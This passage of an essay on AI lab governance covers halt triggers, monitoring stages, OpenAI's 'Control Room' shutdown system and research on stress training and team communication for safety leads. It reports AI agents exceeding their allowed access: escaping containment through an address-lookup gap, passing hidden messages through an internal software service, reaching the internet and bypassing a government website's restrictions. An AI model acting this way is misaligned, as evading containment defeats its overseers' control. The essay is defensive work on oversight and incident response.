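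The remedy is to start with a small response and make long pauses rare. After an alarm, the lab halts one run for a few hours and carries out further checks before it considers a wider pause. Suppose each check is as accurate as the first test and independent of it. If one check finds no danger, the probability of danger falls from 13.9 to 3.3 per cent, which is still above the threshold of 0.8 per cent. If a second check also finds none, the probability falls to 0.7 per cent and the run can resume. About nine in ten false alarms would end there, so staff would face roughly one long pause a year over a false alarm instead of ten. However, 4 per cent of the real dangers that set off an alarm would also pass both checks.

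The checks have to be independent for this to work, so simply running the same test again would not count.

OpenAI already monitors its models in stages. According to its August post, detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces, and they pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that need more. OpenAI describes a milder stage for long sessions in which staff use a model internally: the monitor pauses the session, and the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but the person judging the alarm is also the person whose work it interrupted, so the lab should probably have somebody else judge anything more serious.

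### An alarm that worked and a shutdown that didn't

The 20 September incident is a useful test of these arrangements because the times are public. The model used a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot reported that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

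The trigger worked but the default action didn't, so a lab that had tested only its detection would have thought it was well prepared. The delay was five times the half-hour that OpenAI's August rule allows for ruling out a serious alert, though it's unclear whether the rule covered an alert of this priority.

OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the main figure, which is that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

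1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time that job asks for output from the model, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The 35 seconds arise because the system stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all such requests until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed, and it is a default action in the sense used here because a fault leads to a halt. It also works even if the researcher who wrote a program forgot to include a way of stopping it.

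That is a clear improvement on September, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitor orders a halt. If a person has to decide, that decision will still be the slowest step. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for ordering a halt at every hour of the day, and to know that they don't need anyone else's approval.

### Conditions for resuming

Labs have good reason to set the conditions for resuming a training run before they halt it. Each day of a halt costs money, so a team that defines "safe enough" during one will be tempted to choose a standard it has already met.

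OpenAI's first pause shows how hard it is to set the right condition for ending one. The September escape came 33 days after the company announced stronger controls, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that this suggests the improvements were insufficient. Another explanation is that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and the model found a new one. In either case, fixing the known weaknesses was too weak a condition.

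The second time, OpenAI also required further attacks on its own system before it resumed, and it added two independent layers of blocking, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The model involved did not go back into training, since the company planned a fresh run. Attacking the repaired system is the better kind of condition for resuming because it can show that the repair doesn't work. Labs can also resume the most useful work first. After the July incident, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused.

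### What the labs' frameworks settle

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks describe how each company will manage catastrophic risks from its models, and new laws increasingly rely on them to hold companies accountable.

The clearest triggers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still in development reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

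This settles who decides, but a formal recommendation takes time, and the evidence may be unclear in the meantime. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this by stating that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a sensible default, and it fits the 7 August decision to monitor all of Astra's tool use because the model might be Critical. However, the passage describes past practice and does not commit OpenAI to doing the same every time.

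According to the same document, when OpenAI accepts a risk and proceeds, it records why, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. This is useful because those conditions are, in effect, the next set of triggers. The team that has just studied the model is well placed to write them.

The November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets different safeguards for a model as it moves from research to staff use to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Staff versions can reach the internet, company messages and source code, so isolation offers less protection. A model has to pass a safety review before each move, which gives the lab two points at which it can halt before giving the model more access.

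Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. By August 2026, as its statement about the 186-page report shows, Anthropic saw no need to pause if certain safeguards were in place. Such a condition can be reasonable, but decision makers must then judge whether the safeguards work rather than whether the model is dangerous, and that may be just as hard to settle in an afternoon.

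### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Outside rules set part of a lab's timetable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific time limits.

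| Place | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

OpenAI has added voluntary deadlines for telling the public about model misbehaviour, and any employee may flag a suspected case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company gives itself six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations can take longer, and these are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about. In June, one of OpenAI's agents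 bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September.

The legal reporting deadlines mostly start with an incident, such as a death, a breach or a loss of control, so a startling test result might not start any of them. A lab that discovers a weakness in a widely used cipher might have no legal deadline for telling anyone, even though the stakes are higher than in many reportable incidents. It would need its own rule, perhaps that it calls a named government contact within a day if the weakness affects a system in use. The lab can also draft the notice and check the phone number in advance.

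### Dangers that nobody wrote a trigger for

A list of triggers covers only the dangers its writers thought of. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote files to an internal service that stores software components and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. The first visible sign was that the service became unstable and stopped on 4 July. 日本時事新聞 reports that a security response began the next day, but by Kahn's account OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Hardly anyone would have thought to list a crash of that service as a trigger for halting all training.

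Broader triggers would help. A rule to halt supposedly isolated jobs after any unexplained contact between them would have covered the July messages, whatever route the agents used, provided someone was looking for it. Rules about boundaries are easier to write than rules about abilities, because a lab knows what it has forbidden even when it doesn't know what the model can do.

A lab could use unexpectedly high test scores as a trigger. Before each round of tests, the evaluators would write down the range in which they expect each score to fall. Any score above its range would set off a small response, such as a freeze on new access until a named person has reviewed the result. The response has to be small because some scores will exceed their range by chance. If a lab runs 40 independent tests and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding its range by luck, at least one will do so in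 about 64 per cent of rounds. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had "grown faster than we expected", so a lab that wrote down its forecasts might find scores exceeding them quite often.

Written rules will not cover every danger, so a lab also needs people who can stop the work on their own judgement. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, argues that each of the four groups in OpenAI's decision structure should have a "big red button" for emergencies, and that all four should have to agree before a risky step goes ahead. This makes stopping easier than continuing, which is consistent with the threshold calculation when the possible loss is large, but it also leads to more mistaken halts. If each group wrongly halts work in 2 per cent of weeks, independently of the others, at least one will do so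 in about 8 per cent of weeks. That seems tolerable if an emergency halt lapses after a day unless the named decider extends it. People may still not dare to use the button.

### Rewriting the rules under competition

A company can change the triggers it sets for itself. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025 to say that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. According to AI News, OpenAI's conditions were that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, disclose the adjustment, make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

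The clause makes some sense, because if a rival has already released an equally dangerous system, r is small and a pause achieves less. But OpenAI would itself judge whether most of the conditions were met, at a time when it had strong commercial reasons to decide that they were. If several labs reasoned this way, each could loosen its rules in response to the others while still claiming to be a little safer than the rest.

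The people who apply the rules can change as well. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but triggers are of little use if nobody is assigned to watch for them.

However, OpenAI did pause twice in 2026, even though this hurt its competitive position. Those pauses are better evidence that a lab will stop than any clause in a framework, but both followed embarrassing incidents. A pause over a test result that nobody outside the lab knew about would be more convincing. OpenAI has since proposed limits that all leading labs would share, because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does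 not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check.

Until such limits exist, a lab can at least make its rules harder to change during a crisis. For example, it could require approval from the board's safety committee and a 30-day wait before loosening a trigger, but let anyone with stop authority tighten one immediately. California law already requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. Publication opens a change to criticism, but possibly only after the lab has acted on it. A waiting period would keep the old trigger in force through most crises that last about as long as those of 2026.

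## Stress inoculation and practice under pressure

Even if a lab has a good plan, someone has to carry it out, perhaps at night while a colleague insists that the alarm is false. Two kinds of training prepare people for this. Stress inoculation training teaches people about stress and how to cope with it, then has them practise those coping skills under increasing stress. Pressure training is simpler, in that people practise the skills of their own job while a trainer adds pressure. Researchers have tested both on students, athletes, police officers and doctors, so what follows about labs is inference.

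### From phobias to warships

The psychologist Donald Meichenbaum and a colleague developed stress inoculation in the early 1970s to treat phobias, and therapists later used it for pain and anger. It is named after vaccination because the trainer exposes people to enough stress to make them use their defences, but not enough to overwhelm them.

The armed forces had to adapt the therapy to their own needs. Driskell and Johnston point out in *Stress Exposure Training* that it relied on a skilled therapist working with one person at a time, mainly to relieve anxiety, depression or anger. A navy has to train many people at once, and it cares most about how well they do their jobs. Driskell and Johnston's version keeps the three phases but fits the content of each to the job. For example, sailors in a warship's combat information centre learn how noise and time pressure will affect them, practise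 making decisions and juggling tasks, and then do both in a simulator with the noise and time pressure added.

The method has since spread to very different settings. In *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*, Johnston and Patton (2022) studied US Army squads on a three-day course. *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* describes courses that imitate the stress of being taken prisoner.

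### The three phases in a lab

Suppose a lab wants to train the safety leads who may have to order a halt.

In the first phase, trainees learn what the situation will be like, how their bodies will react and which mistakes they are likely to make. This should make the real event less strange and so less distracting. The lab could spend half an hour on the failed shutdown in OpenAI's September incident. The trainer could explain why a safety lead under stress may well remember to stop the run but forget that colleagues can still use a saved copy of the model.

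The second phase teaches skills. *Enhancing Performance Under Stress* (2014), a RAND review for the US Air Force, lists several, including slow breathing, controlling attention, mental rehearsal and setting priorities. Safety leads could practise taking one slow breath before giving an order, writing facts and guesses in separate columns, and answering the three decision-control questions aloud.

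Another technique is overlearning, which means repeating an action long after people can do it correctly, until it becomes automatic. RAND considers this suitable for actions that are always the same, such as checking safety equipment, but warns that it may make people less able to adapt. A lab could safely have staff overlearn how to cut off access to a model, but it should not have them practice reaching the same interpretation repeatedly, for example by running ten drills in a row in which a startling score turns out to be a grading error.

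In the third phase, trainees use the skills under rising stress. The trainer raises the level only after they have succeeded at the current one:

1. The monitor raises an alarm, and the safety lead works through it with no time limit.
2. The safety lead has 30 minutes to deal with a similar alarm, and two people keep phoning.
3. A new test result contradicts the alarm, and the chief executive wants to know within five minutes whether tomorrow's launch is off.

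It is unclear how much each phase contributes. RAND found only one randomised study that compared them, a 1984 experiment on work stress among nurses. All three phases together worked best, and the skills phase seemed to matter most. RAND also found that the Air Force exposed its battlefield airmen to plenty of stress but taught them coping skills inconsistently. A lab could easily make the same mistake, because a tough exercise is more exciting to organise than a lesson in coping skills.

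### What stress inoculation achieves

The main evidence is a 1996 meta-analysis by Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*. It pooled 37 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Together, the studies included 1,837 participants and 70 tests of the training's effect.

| Outcome | Tests | r | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|---|
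| Performance anxiety (nerves about a particular task, such as an exam) | 19 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| State anxiety (how anxious someone feels at the time) | 40 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

A performance improvement of d = 0.62 would be well worth a few hours of a safety lead's time, but the estimate is fragile. Ten of the 11 performance tests took place in laboratories. The only field test was of a school programme that taught 24 students to cope with exams, and its r of 0.85 corresponds to a d of more than 3, which is hard to believe. Without that test, the pooled r falls to 0.24 and the d to about 0.5.

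Some of the reduction in anxiety probably comes from attention and the expectation of improvement rather than from the method itself. For performance anxiety, r was 0.59 when the control group received nothing and 0.38 when it spent the same amount of time on another activity. The effect on performance showed no such gap, although only two tests used the stricter comparison.

People who had more training sessions became less anxious, but they did not perform better. Saunders and colleagues suggest this is because most of the courses aimed to reduce anxiety. They also found too few studies of practice under gradually rising stress to tell whether it helps. Armies and navies rely on this part of the method most, but the best-known evidence for stress inoculation barely covers it.

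### Acting it out or imagining it

In some courses people acted out a stressful situation, while in others they imagined it. Acting improved performance much more (r = 0.48, against 0.16 for imagery), but imagery reduced performance anxiety more (r = 0.61, against 0.27 for acting). A lab that judged its training by how relaxed people felt afterwards would therefore choose imagery, even though it improves performance less.

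The comparison is rough because it sets three tests of acting, one of them the school programme, against seven of imagery. Without that programme, the figure for acting drops to about 0.38, still more than twice the figure for imagery. The two sets of studies may also have differed in other ways. Even so, a safety lead should probably practise the halt order by saying it aloud to a real engineer, since this takes hardly longer than imagining it.

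### How many people to train at once

Training improved performance less in larger groups. Saunders and colleagues fitted the formula

z = 0.689 − 0.046 × group size,

where z is Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation that is easier to average. To turn it back into r:

r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

For a group of six, z is 0.689 − 0.276 = 0.413, which gives an r of 0.39 and a d of about 0.85. For a group of 12, z is 0.689 − 0.552 = 0.137, which gives an r of 0.14 and a d of about 0.27. Doubling the group would remove about two-thirds of the benefit, and a group of 15 would get no benefit.

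The school programme distorts this result too. Saunders and colleagues recorded it as one-to-one training, so the smallest group has the largest effect in the set. A line fitted to the other ten tests has a slope of only about −0.021. It predicts an r of 0.26 for six people and 0.15 for 12, but the set of studies is too small to establish even that slope with any confidence. A lab with 12 people to train should still probably split them into two groups, because a second session takes little extra effort and everyone gets more turns.

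### Practising the job under pressure

Stress inoculation mostly teaches people to manage their reactions. In pressure training, people practise the task itself under pressure, and may or may not be taught how to cope. *Pressure training for performance domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2021) pooled 14 studies with 394 participants. Ten studies were about sport and four were about police firearms training. The control groups practised the same amount without the added pressure, so extra practice can't explain the results.

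The most common way to add pressure was to have someone, such as a coach, judge the performance. Other studies used prize money or forfeits, such as cleaning the changing room. In the police studies, opponents fired back at the officers with soap bullets, and in one study a miss could hit a live "hostage".

People who had trained under pressure did better when tested under pressure (g = 0.85). The average effect was 0.67 without one study of police SWAT trainees, which found a far larger effect than the rest. In one golf experiment with a roughly average effect, the pressure-trained group holed over 2.5 more putts out of 25 than the control group. In a police experiment, pressure-trained officers were 14 per cent more accurate.

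The published abstract and the accepted manuscript give different confidence intervals for the lower figure. The abstract gives 0.43 to 1.12, which is probably a slip, because an interval of this type should be centred on the estimate. The manuscript's main text gives 0.41 to 0.94, which is centred on 0.67 and fits the other results. Either way, the effect is unlikely to be zero for the kinds of task in these studies.

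More training was not clearly better. The three studies with more than five sessions had the smallest average effect (g = 0.42), but the interval ran from −0.65 to 1.50, so this is very weak evidence that long courses are worse. Both novices and experienced people benefited, which is encouraging for a lab whose leaders have worked in the field for years. But Low and colleagues note that participants were tested under the same kind of pressure they had trained with, and hardly any studies checked whether the effect lasted.

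A lab gains little by putting its leaders under pressure, for instance on a gruelling outdoor course, unless they also practise the decisions they will have to make. In an experiment with dart players, those who practised under pressure kept up their performance in a later test under pressure, while those who had only been exposed to pressure got worse.

Making a drill's scenario harder may not add much pressure. Raising the consequences of failure seems to make athletes more anxious than making the task harder does. For lab leaders, having a member of the board's safety committee watch the drill and ask questions afterwards may add more pressure than a third conflicting test result.

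### Telling people that stress can help

Reappraisal is even easier to provide. People learn from a short text or video that a racing heart is a sign that the body is preparing to perform, so they should treat it as helpful. In the challenge and threat model, this adds to the resources people think they have, and so might move them from a threat state towards a challenge state.

Bosshard and Gomez (2024), in *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress‑is‑enhancing mindset interventions on task performance*, pooled 35 randomised studies with 5,638 participants and found a small improvement in performance (d = 0.23). Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. Correcting for this reduced d to 0.14, so the average person who received an intervention did better than about 56 per cent of those who did not. A new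 study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a fairly large positive one.

Reappraisal seemed to help more with tasks in front of other people, such as a business pitch or a salary negotiation (d = 0.34), than with written tests (d = 0.20), though this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the message would help a leader who has to tell colleagues about a halt more than one reviewing test results alone. The participants' average age was 22.6, and most tasks were exams or similar, so executives may react differently. But the message takes three minutes, so a lab could include it in the first phase of training without expecting much from it.

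### Trials with doctors and novice pilots

Lab leaders are more like doctors than golfers, because they have to work out what is wrong as well as act. In *Optimizing performance through stress training* (Goldberg, Mazzei and colleagues, 2018), 65 of 137 trainee surgeons learned relaxation, focus, positive self-talk and visualisation, and did some team building. All 137 then treated a simulated trauma patient with a life-threatening problem. The trained group reached the right diagnosis in 2.2 minutes on average, compared with 2.8 for the control group, and had slightly higher scores for technique. Both differences were only just statistically significant.

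An earlier and much smaller study, *Stress training for the surgical resident* (2013), tested 26 trainee surgeons. Those given stress training scored 5 per cent higher on a checklist, a difference that could easily be chance, and were no less anxious. This is compatible with what Goldberg and colleagues found, since a study of 26 people would usually miss an effect as small as theirs.

Aronson, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Brief Mental Skills Training on Emergency Medicine Residents’ Stress Response*, tested training closer to what a busy lab might do. They gave trainee emergency doctors a 20-minute lesson in four steps: breathing slowly, talking to themselves positively, picturing success, and focusing with a cue word. A month later, the doctors had a five-minute refresher and then treated a simulated critically ill patient. Neither their anxiety scores nor their heart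 rates differed significantly from the control group's.

This trial is weaker evidence against brief training than it looks. Only 25 of the 61 participants had the lesson, when the design called for at least 36. Another 23 joined the control group on the day, so they were not randomly assigned. The researchers did not track whether the doctors had practised in the intervening month, or analyse how well they treated the patient. The lesson could have improved treatment without making anyone calmer.

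The doctors liked the training, though, and 91 per cent of the trained group called the topic very relevant, compared with 26 per cent of the control group. In the 2013 surgical study, 91 per cent of those trained also rated their training as valuable. Enthusiastic feedback from executives would therefore be poor evidence that a course had worked.

Trials of mental rehearsal, in which surgeons go through an operation in their heads, have had mixed results. Cragg, Mushtaq and colleagues (2021) trained surgeons to use such techniques in the operating theatre, and their assessed performance in real operations improved (*Surgical cognitive simulation improves real-world surgical performance*). In a randomised trial with novice surgeons, *Does mental imagery make a difference in virtual reality simulation training?*, one short session of mental rehearsal did not significantly improve performance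 on a virtual-reality simulator, but the novices handled tissue better on a simpler training box. Tjønnås and colleagues reported that mental training reduced the stress surgeons felt in several studies and improved their technique in some, but did not always change bodily measures of stress.

In *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* (2011), McClernon, McCauley and colleagues taught 30 people with no flying experience to make turns in a simulator. A randomly chosen half then put one foot in ice water. An experimenter told them to breathe normally, concentrate on the task and watch the limits they had to fly within, and they flew for ten minutes with the foot still in the water. The other half flew for ten minutes without the ice water.

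After a short break, everyone took the controls of a real light aircraft for 15 minutes. The group with stress training flew more smoothly, and flight instructors who didn't know which training each person had received gave that group higher marks. This is a good result for about 15 minutes of stress training, and the benefit carried over from cold water to real flight, which is a different kind of stress. But the sample was small, and participants followed instructions and didn't have to decide where to go.

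RAND's review also describes one success and one failure from military settings. After psychological skills training, people could hold their breath in cold water for 44 seconds, up from 25, while a control group's time fell from 24 to 21. But a course based on stress inoculation did not raise graduation rates among Air Force recruits. All those recruits had been sent for a psychological evaluation, and most of those who left did so for reasons unrelated to stress, so the training had little chance to make a difference. RAND concluded that research on performance, as opposed to anxiety, was still at an early stage.

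### Why calmer people don't always decide better

Several of these studies measured both anxiety and performance, and the two often failed to move together.

| Study and training | Effect on anxiety or felt stress | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, courses with imagery | Large fall in performance anxiety | Small improvement |
| Dart players who practised under pressure | Still anxious | Kept up their performance |
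| Goldberg and colleagues, stress training for surgeons | No clear difference | Faster diagnosis, slightly better technique |
| McClernon and colleagues, stress training for novice pilots | No clear difference | Smoother flying |

Anxiety is only one of many causes of error. A safety lead who doesn't know that an outside company has a copy of the model won't think to cut off that company's access, even if she is calm.

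Anxious people can also compensate by trying harder. In the dart experiment, both groups put in more effort when they were anxious, but the extra effort helped only those who had practised while anxious. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, describes the theory behind this, which is that pressure makes people want to try harder, and training under pressure may teach them to put the extra effort into the task instead of into worrying. If the theory is right, the aim of training is for leaders to work well while anxious, and a lab needn't wait for them to calm down before they decide.

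The way researchers measure anxiety may also explain some of the gap. They often ask people how they feel, and people who have just finished a course on stress may expect to feel better, or think they should. Expectation alone is less likely to produce a faster diagnosis.

Anxiety can be useful information. If a leader is uneasy because two test results contradict each other, a technique that removes the unease without resolving the contradiction could lead to a worse decision. None of these studies tested for this, because in nearly all of them the right response was clear and people only had to produce it.

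### What carries over to executives

The main obstacle to applying these results to lab executives is that pressure training can protect a skill someone already has but can't teach a missing one. A golfer knows where the ball should go, and the training can help her hit it there under pressure. If nobody knows what a new AI capability will lead to outside the lab, executives can't learn this by practising under pressure.

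Some parts of a lab's response do resemble the tasks in these studies, because there is a right way to do them:

- ordering a halt and confirming that the run has really stopped
- cutting off access to every copy of the model
- telling a real security alert from a false one, for engineers who have seen many
- giving the next person on duty an accurate account of what is known

Pressure training would probably help with these, perhaps nearly as much as it helps police officers to shoot accurately. There is much less reason to expect it to help with deciding whether to release a model or what to tell a government. The closest evidence comes from the surgeons' faster diagnoses and from an experiment in which international badminton players had to anticipate play. Players who had practised under pressure stayed accurate when tested under pressure, while the others became less accurate. Both tasks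 involve judgement, but the surgeons and players quickly learned whether they were right, which lab leaders often won't.

For the harder decisions, a lab could instead train and score how leaders make them. In timed, observed exercises, trainers could check whether the leader states a goal, asks what evidence would change the decision, and notices when someone reports a fact that doesn't fit. Trainers can judge these behaviours even when they can't say which decision was correct. Leaders can practise them, though it is uncertain whether they lead to better decisions.

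A lab could test the training by randomly assigning half of its safety leads to practice under pressure and the other half to the same practice without pressure. Some weeks later, it would run a drill for everyone and count the steps each person missed. With 20 people, the study could reliably detect only a standardized effect (d) of about 1.3 or larger, twice the 0.67 found in sport and policing. Detecting an effect of 0.67 would take about 72 people, so several labs would probably have to pool their results.

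### Overconfidence and too much stress

Building confidence is one of the three stated goals of stress exposure training. Driskell and Johnston write that the training works only if people experience success, and that people who feel able to cope are less distracted. This makes sense for divers and pilots, because their success in training is a fair sign of skill. A lab leader who succeeds in five drills has solved five problems that a trainer made up, but may become just as confident of reading a real capability jump correctly. In simulated incidents, British fire officers' confidence was a poor guide to their knowledge, even though they had far more relevant experience than a lab leader would.

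Lab trainers should therefore try to build leaders' confidence in the procedure but not in any particular interpretation. They could include drills in which the obvious explanation is wrong, and ask leaders to write down how likely they think each explanation is before the trainers reveal the answer. A leader who was 95 per cent sure that a result was a grading error, and then learns that the model really had the ability, will probably remember the mistake. The method depends on leaders experiencing success, which too many of these drills would undermine, so most drills should be ones that a competent leader can handle.

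Training can also be too stressful. RAND found almost no research on which stressors to use, and warned that some could be counterproductive or even harmful. It recommended careful oversight by psychologists and medical staff, and suggested that the Air Force consider a board to review the severity of the training. Trainers should also tell trainees how intense the stress will get. Otherwise trainees may come to expect future crises to be far worse than they are, which could make a leader more frightened of a real alarm.

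The sources differ on when to introduce pressure. Low and colleagues suggest it can come early, because novices benefited from it before they had mastered the skill. RAND recommends that people master the skill first, since several stressors at once may interfere with learning. Both could be right for different tasks. All the novices in Low and colleagues' analysis had a single session, which suits a simple skill such as putting. A procedure for halting a run and securing the model has many more steps, so people should be able to complete it calmly before a trainer adds a clock and an observer.

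Drills carry some risks specific to labs. If executives think a poor performance will count against them for promotion, the pressure will be realistic, but they may hide their doubts and choose whatever is easiest to defend. Trainers also shouldn't let staff believe a practice alarm is real, because someone might stop a real training run or phone a government contact. After one such mistake, people could wonder whether the next real alarm is a drill.

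## Team roles, communication and speaking up

A safety lead who has practised under pressure may still leave a copy of the model running, because the one engineer who knows about it assumes somebody has told her. British emergency commanders described many failures of this kind in the interviews on decision inertia. *Joint Decision Making in the Real-World* (Power and Alison, 2016) distinguished difficulties caused by the incident, such as missing information, from those caused by the team. The team difficulties arose when colleagues failed to pass on updates, misjudged what another service could do, didn't know their own responsibilities or competed for command.

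Power and Alison recommend that training focus on the team, because nobody can do much about the uncertainty of the incident itself. This makes sense, though interviews can't show how much time such training would save. A review of Britain's response to the 2007 floods found that confusion about roles and a lack of overall leadership had contributed to significant delays.

### Fifty commanders who agreed to save life

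British guidance gives the police, fire and ambulance services two common goals, to save life and to reduce harm. *Offence or Defence?* examined whether commanders who share these goals are trying to do the same thing. Fifty commanders, with an average of 24 years' service, formed 13 teams and responded to a simulated attack by gunmen at a city railway station. Each team sat in one room with maps, received updates as the attack unfolded and recorded its joint decisions in a time-stamped log. Afterwards, each commander listed their three most important goals.

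| Goal | Police | Fire | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save life or treat patients | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| Find or stop the attackers | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Build a shared picture or work jointly | 11% | 24% | 30% |
| Protect the wider public | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| Protect emergency responders | 20% | 26% | 17% |
| Prepare for what follows the incident | 7% | 5% | 0% |

The commanders hadn't noticed how much they differed. When asked whether the services' goals were inconsistent, they answered 2.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

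Teams need people with different goals, since someone has to look for the gunmen while others treat the wounded. These differences become a problem when a decision affects several goals at once. Late in the exercise, people were bleeding to death in the station, and staff without the right training or protective equipment volunteered to go in. A commander who mainly wants to treat patients will probably see the volunteers as help, while one who mainly wants to protect responders will see them as more potential casualties, though both can say they are saving life.

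Teams whose members mostly listed defensive goals answered the volunteers within two or three minutes, usually by refusing. The other teams took five to 36 minutes. The defensive teams had been slower on an earlier decision, so neither group was consistently faster. The commanders wrote down their goals after the exercise, so the decision may have shaped the goals they listed. The study didn't measure whether the decisions were good.

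Staff in an AI lab could easily have the same misunderstanding. They might all agree to "handle this safely" and mean the following, which is a guess based on their jobs:

| Staff | Likely first aim | What they may ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Find out whether the result is real | More tests on the running model |
| Safety | Prevent harm from the new ability | A halt and restricted access |
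| Security | Contain a leak and preserve the evidence | Isolated systems, and few people told |
| Legal | Meet reporting duties | Care about what staff put in writing |
| Communications | Avoid a false public statement | Silence until the facts are settled |

Some of these requests conflict. Security may isolate a system that researchers need for their tests. If the lawyers discourage staff from speculating in writing, the next shift may not learn which explanations the team has already considered. *Offence or Defence?* suggests displaying each service's current top three objectives on a shared screen. A lab could use a whiteboard and update it at the start of each meeting.

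### One lead, and someone else to keep track

When such requests conflict, an incident lead has to choose between them. This one person sets the immediate aim, gives the main orders and settles disputes. The lead needn't be the most senior person or the one who knows most about the model. A chief executive is probably a poor choice, because the board, investors and government will all want to talk to her. The head of the project that might have to stop is an even worse choice.

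Power and Alison warn against requiring all the services to agree on each decision, and prefer that each use its own expertise in a clearly defined role. A team can do this under a single lead, as long as she decides what has to happen and leaves the method to the specialists. For example, she can order that only the test team keeps access, and let the security engineers work out how to cut off everyone else.

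The lead also needs someone to monitor the whole situation. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while they dealt with a landing gear fault. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The crew had known that fuel was getting low, but the captain didn't respond when the others mentioned it, and they didn't press the point.

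In a lab, someone other than the lead could act as tracker, keeping one page with the confirmed facts, the guesses, the decisions and when the next result is due. The tracker should have no other task and should be allowed to interrupt. If the lead expected that only the test team would have access by 6:10, the tracker checks the logs at 6:10, even if everyone else is arguing about the launch. The lead also has less to keep in mind under stress. However, a small night shift may not have anyone to spare for this role.

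### Read-back and handover

Pilots and surgical teams use read-back, also called check-back or closed-loop communication, to catch orders that someone has misheard or that nobody has taken on. It has four steps:

1. The lead addresses one person by name and gives the order.
2. That person repeats it.
3. The lead confirms or corrects it.
4. The person reports back when the action is complete.

People are likely to skip the last step, though it may be the most important one in a lab. In OpenAI's September incident, someone acknowledged the alert long before the run stopped. An acknowledgement confirms only that a person has seen the message, so the lead should treat a run as active until someone has checked that it has stopped producing output.

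Read-back also fails if two people use the same name for different things. Aboard the USS Vincennes, a sailor could have repeated the airliner's old track number correctly and still have been talking about the wrong plane. Labs often have several saved copies of a model with similar names, so an order should include the copy's exact identifier and where it is running. Repeating every remark would be tedious, and staff would soon stop, so a lab should probably reserve read-back for halts, changes of access and messages to outsiders.

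In a crisis that lasts for days, the team also has to pass what it knows to people who have been asleep. Hospitals teach a set order for this called ISBAR, which stands for identity, situation, background, assessment and recommendation. For a lab, the assessment matters most, because the incoming team can easily mistake an overnight guess for a fact. The outgoing lead should explain how sure the team is and what would change its mind. The incoming lead should then repeat the main points, and both should announce the exact minute command changes, so that the lab always has exactly one lead.

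### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

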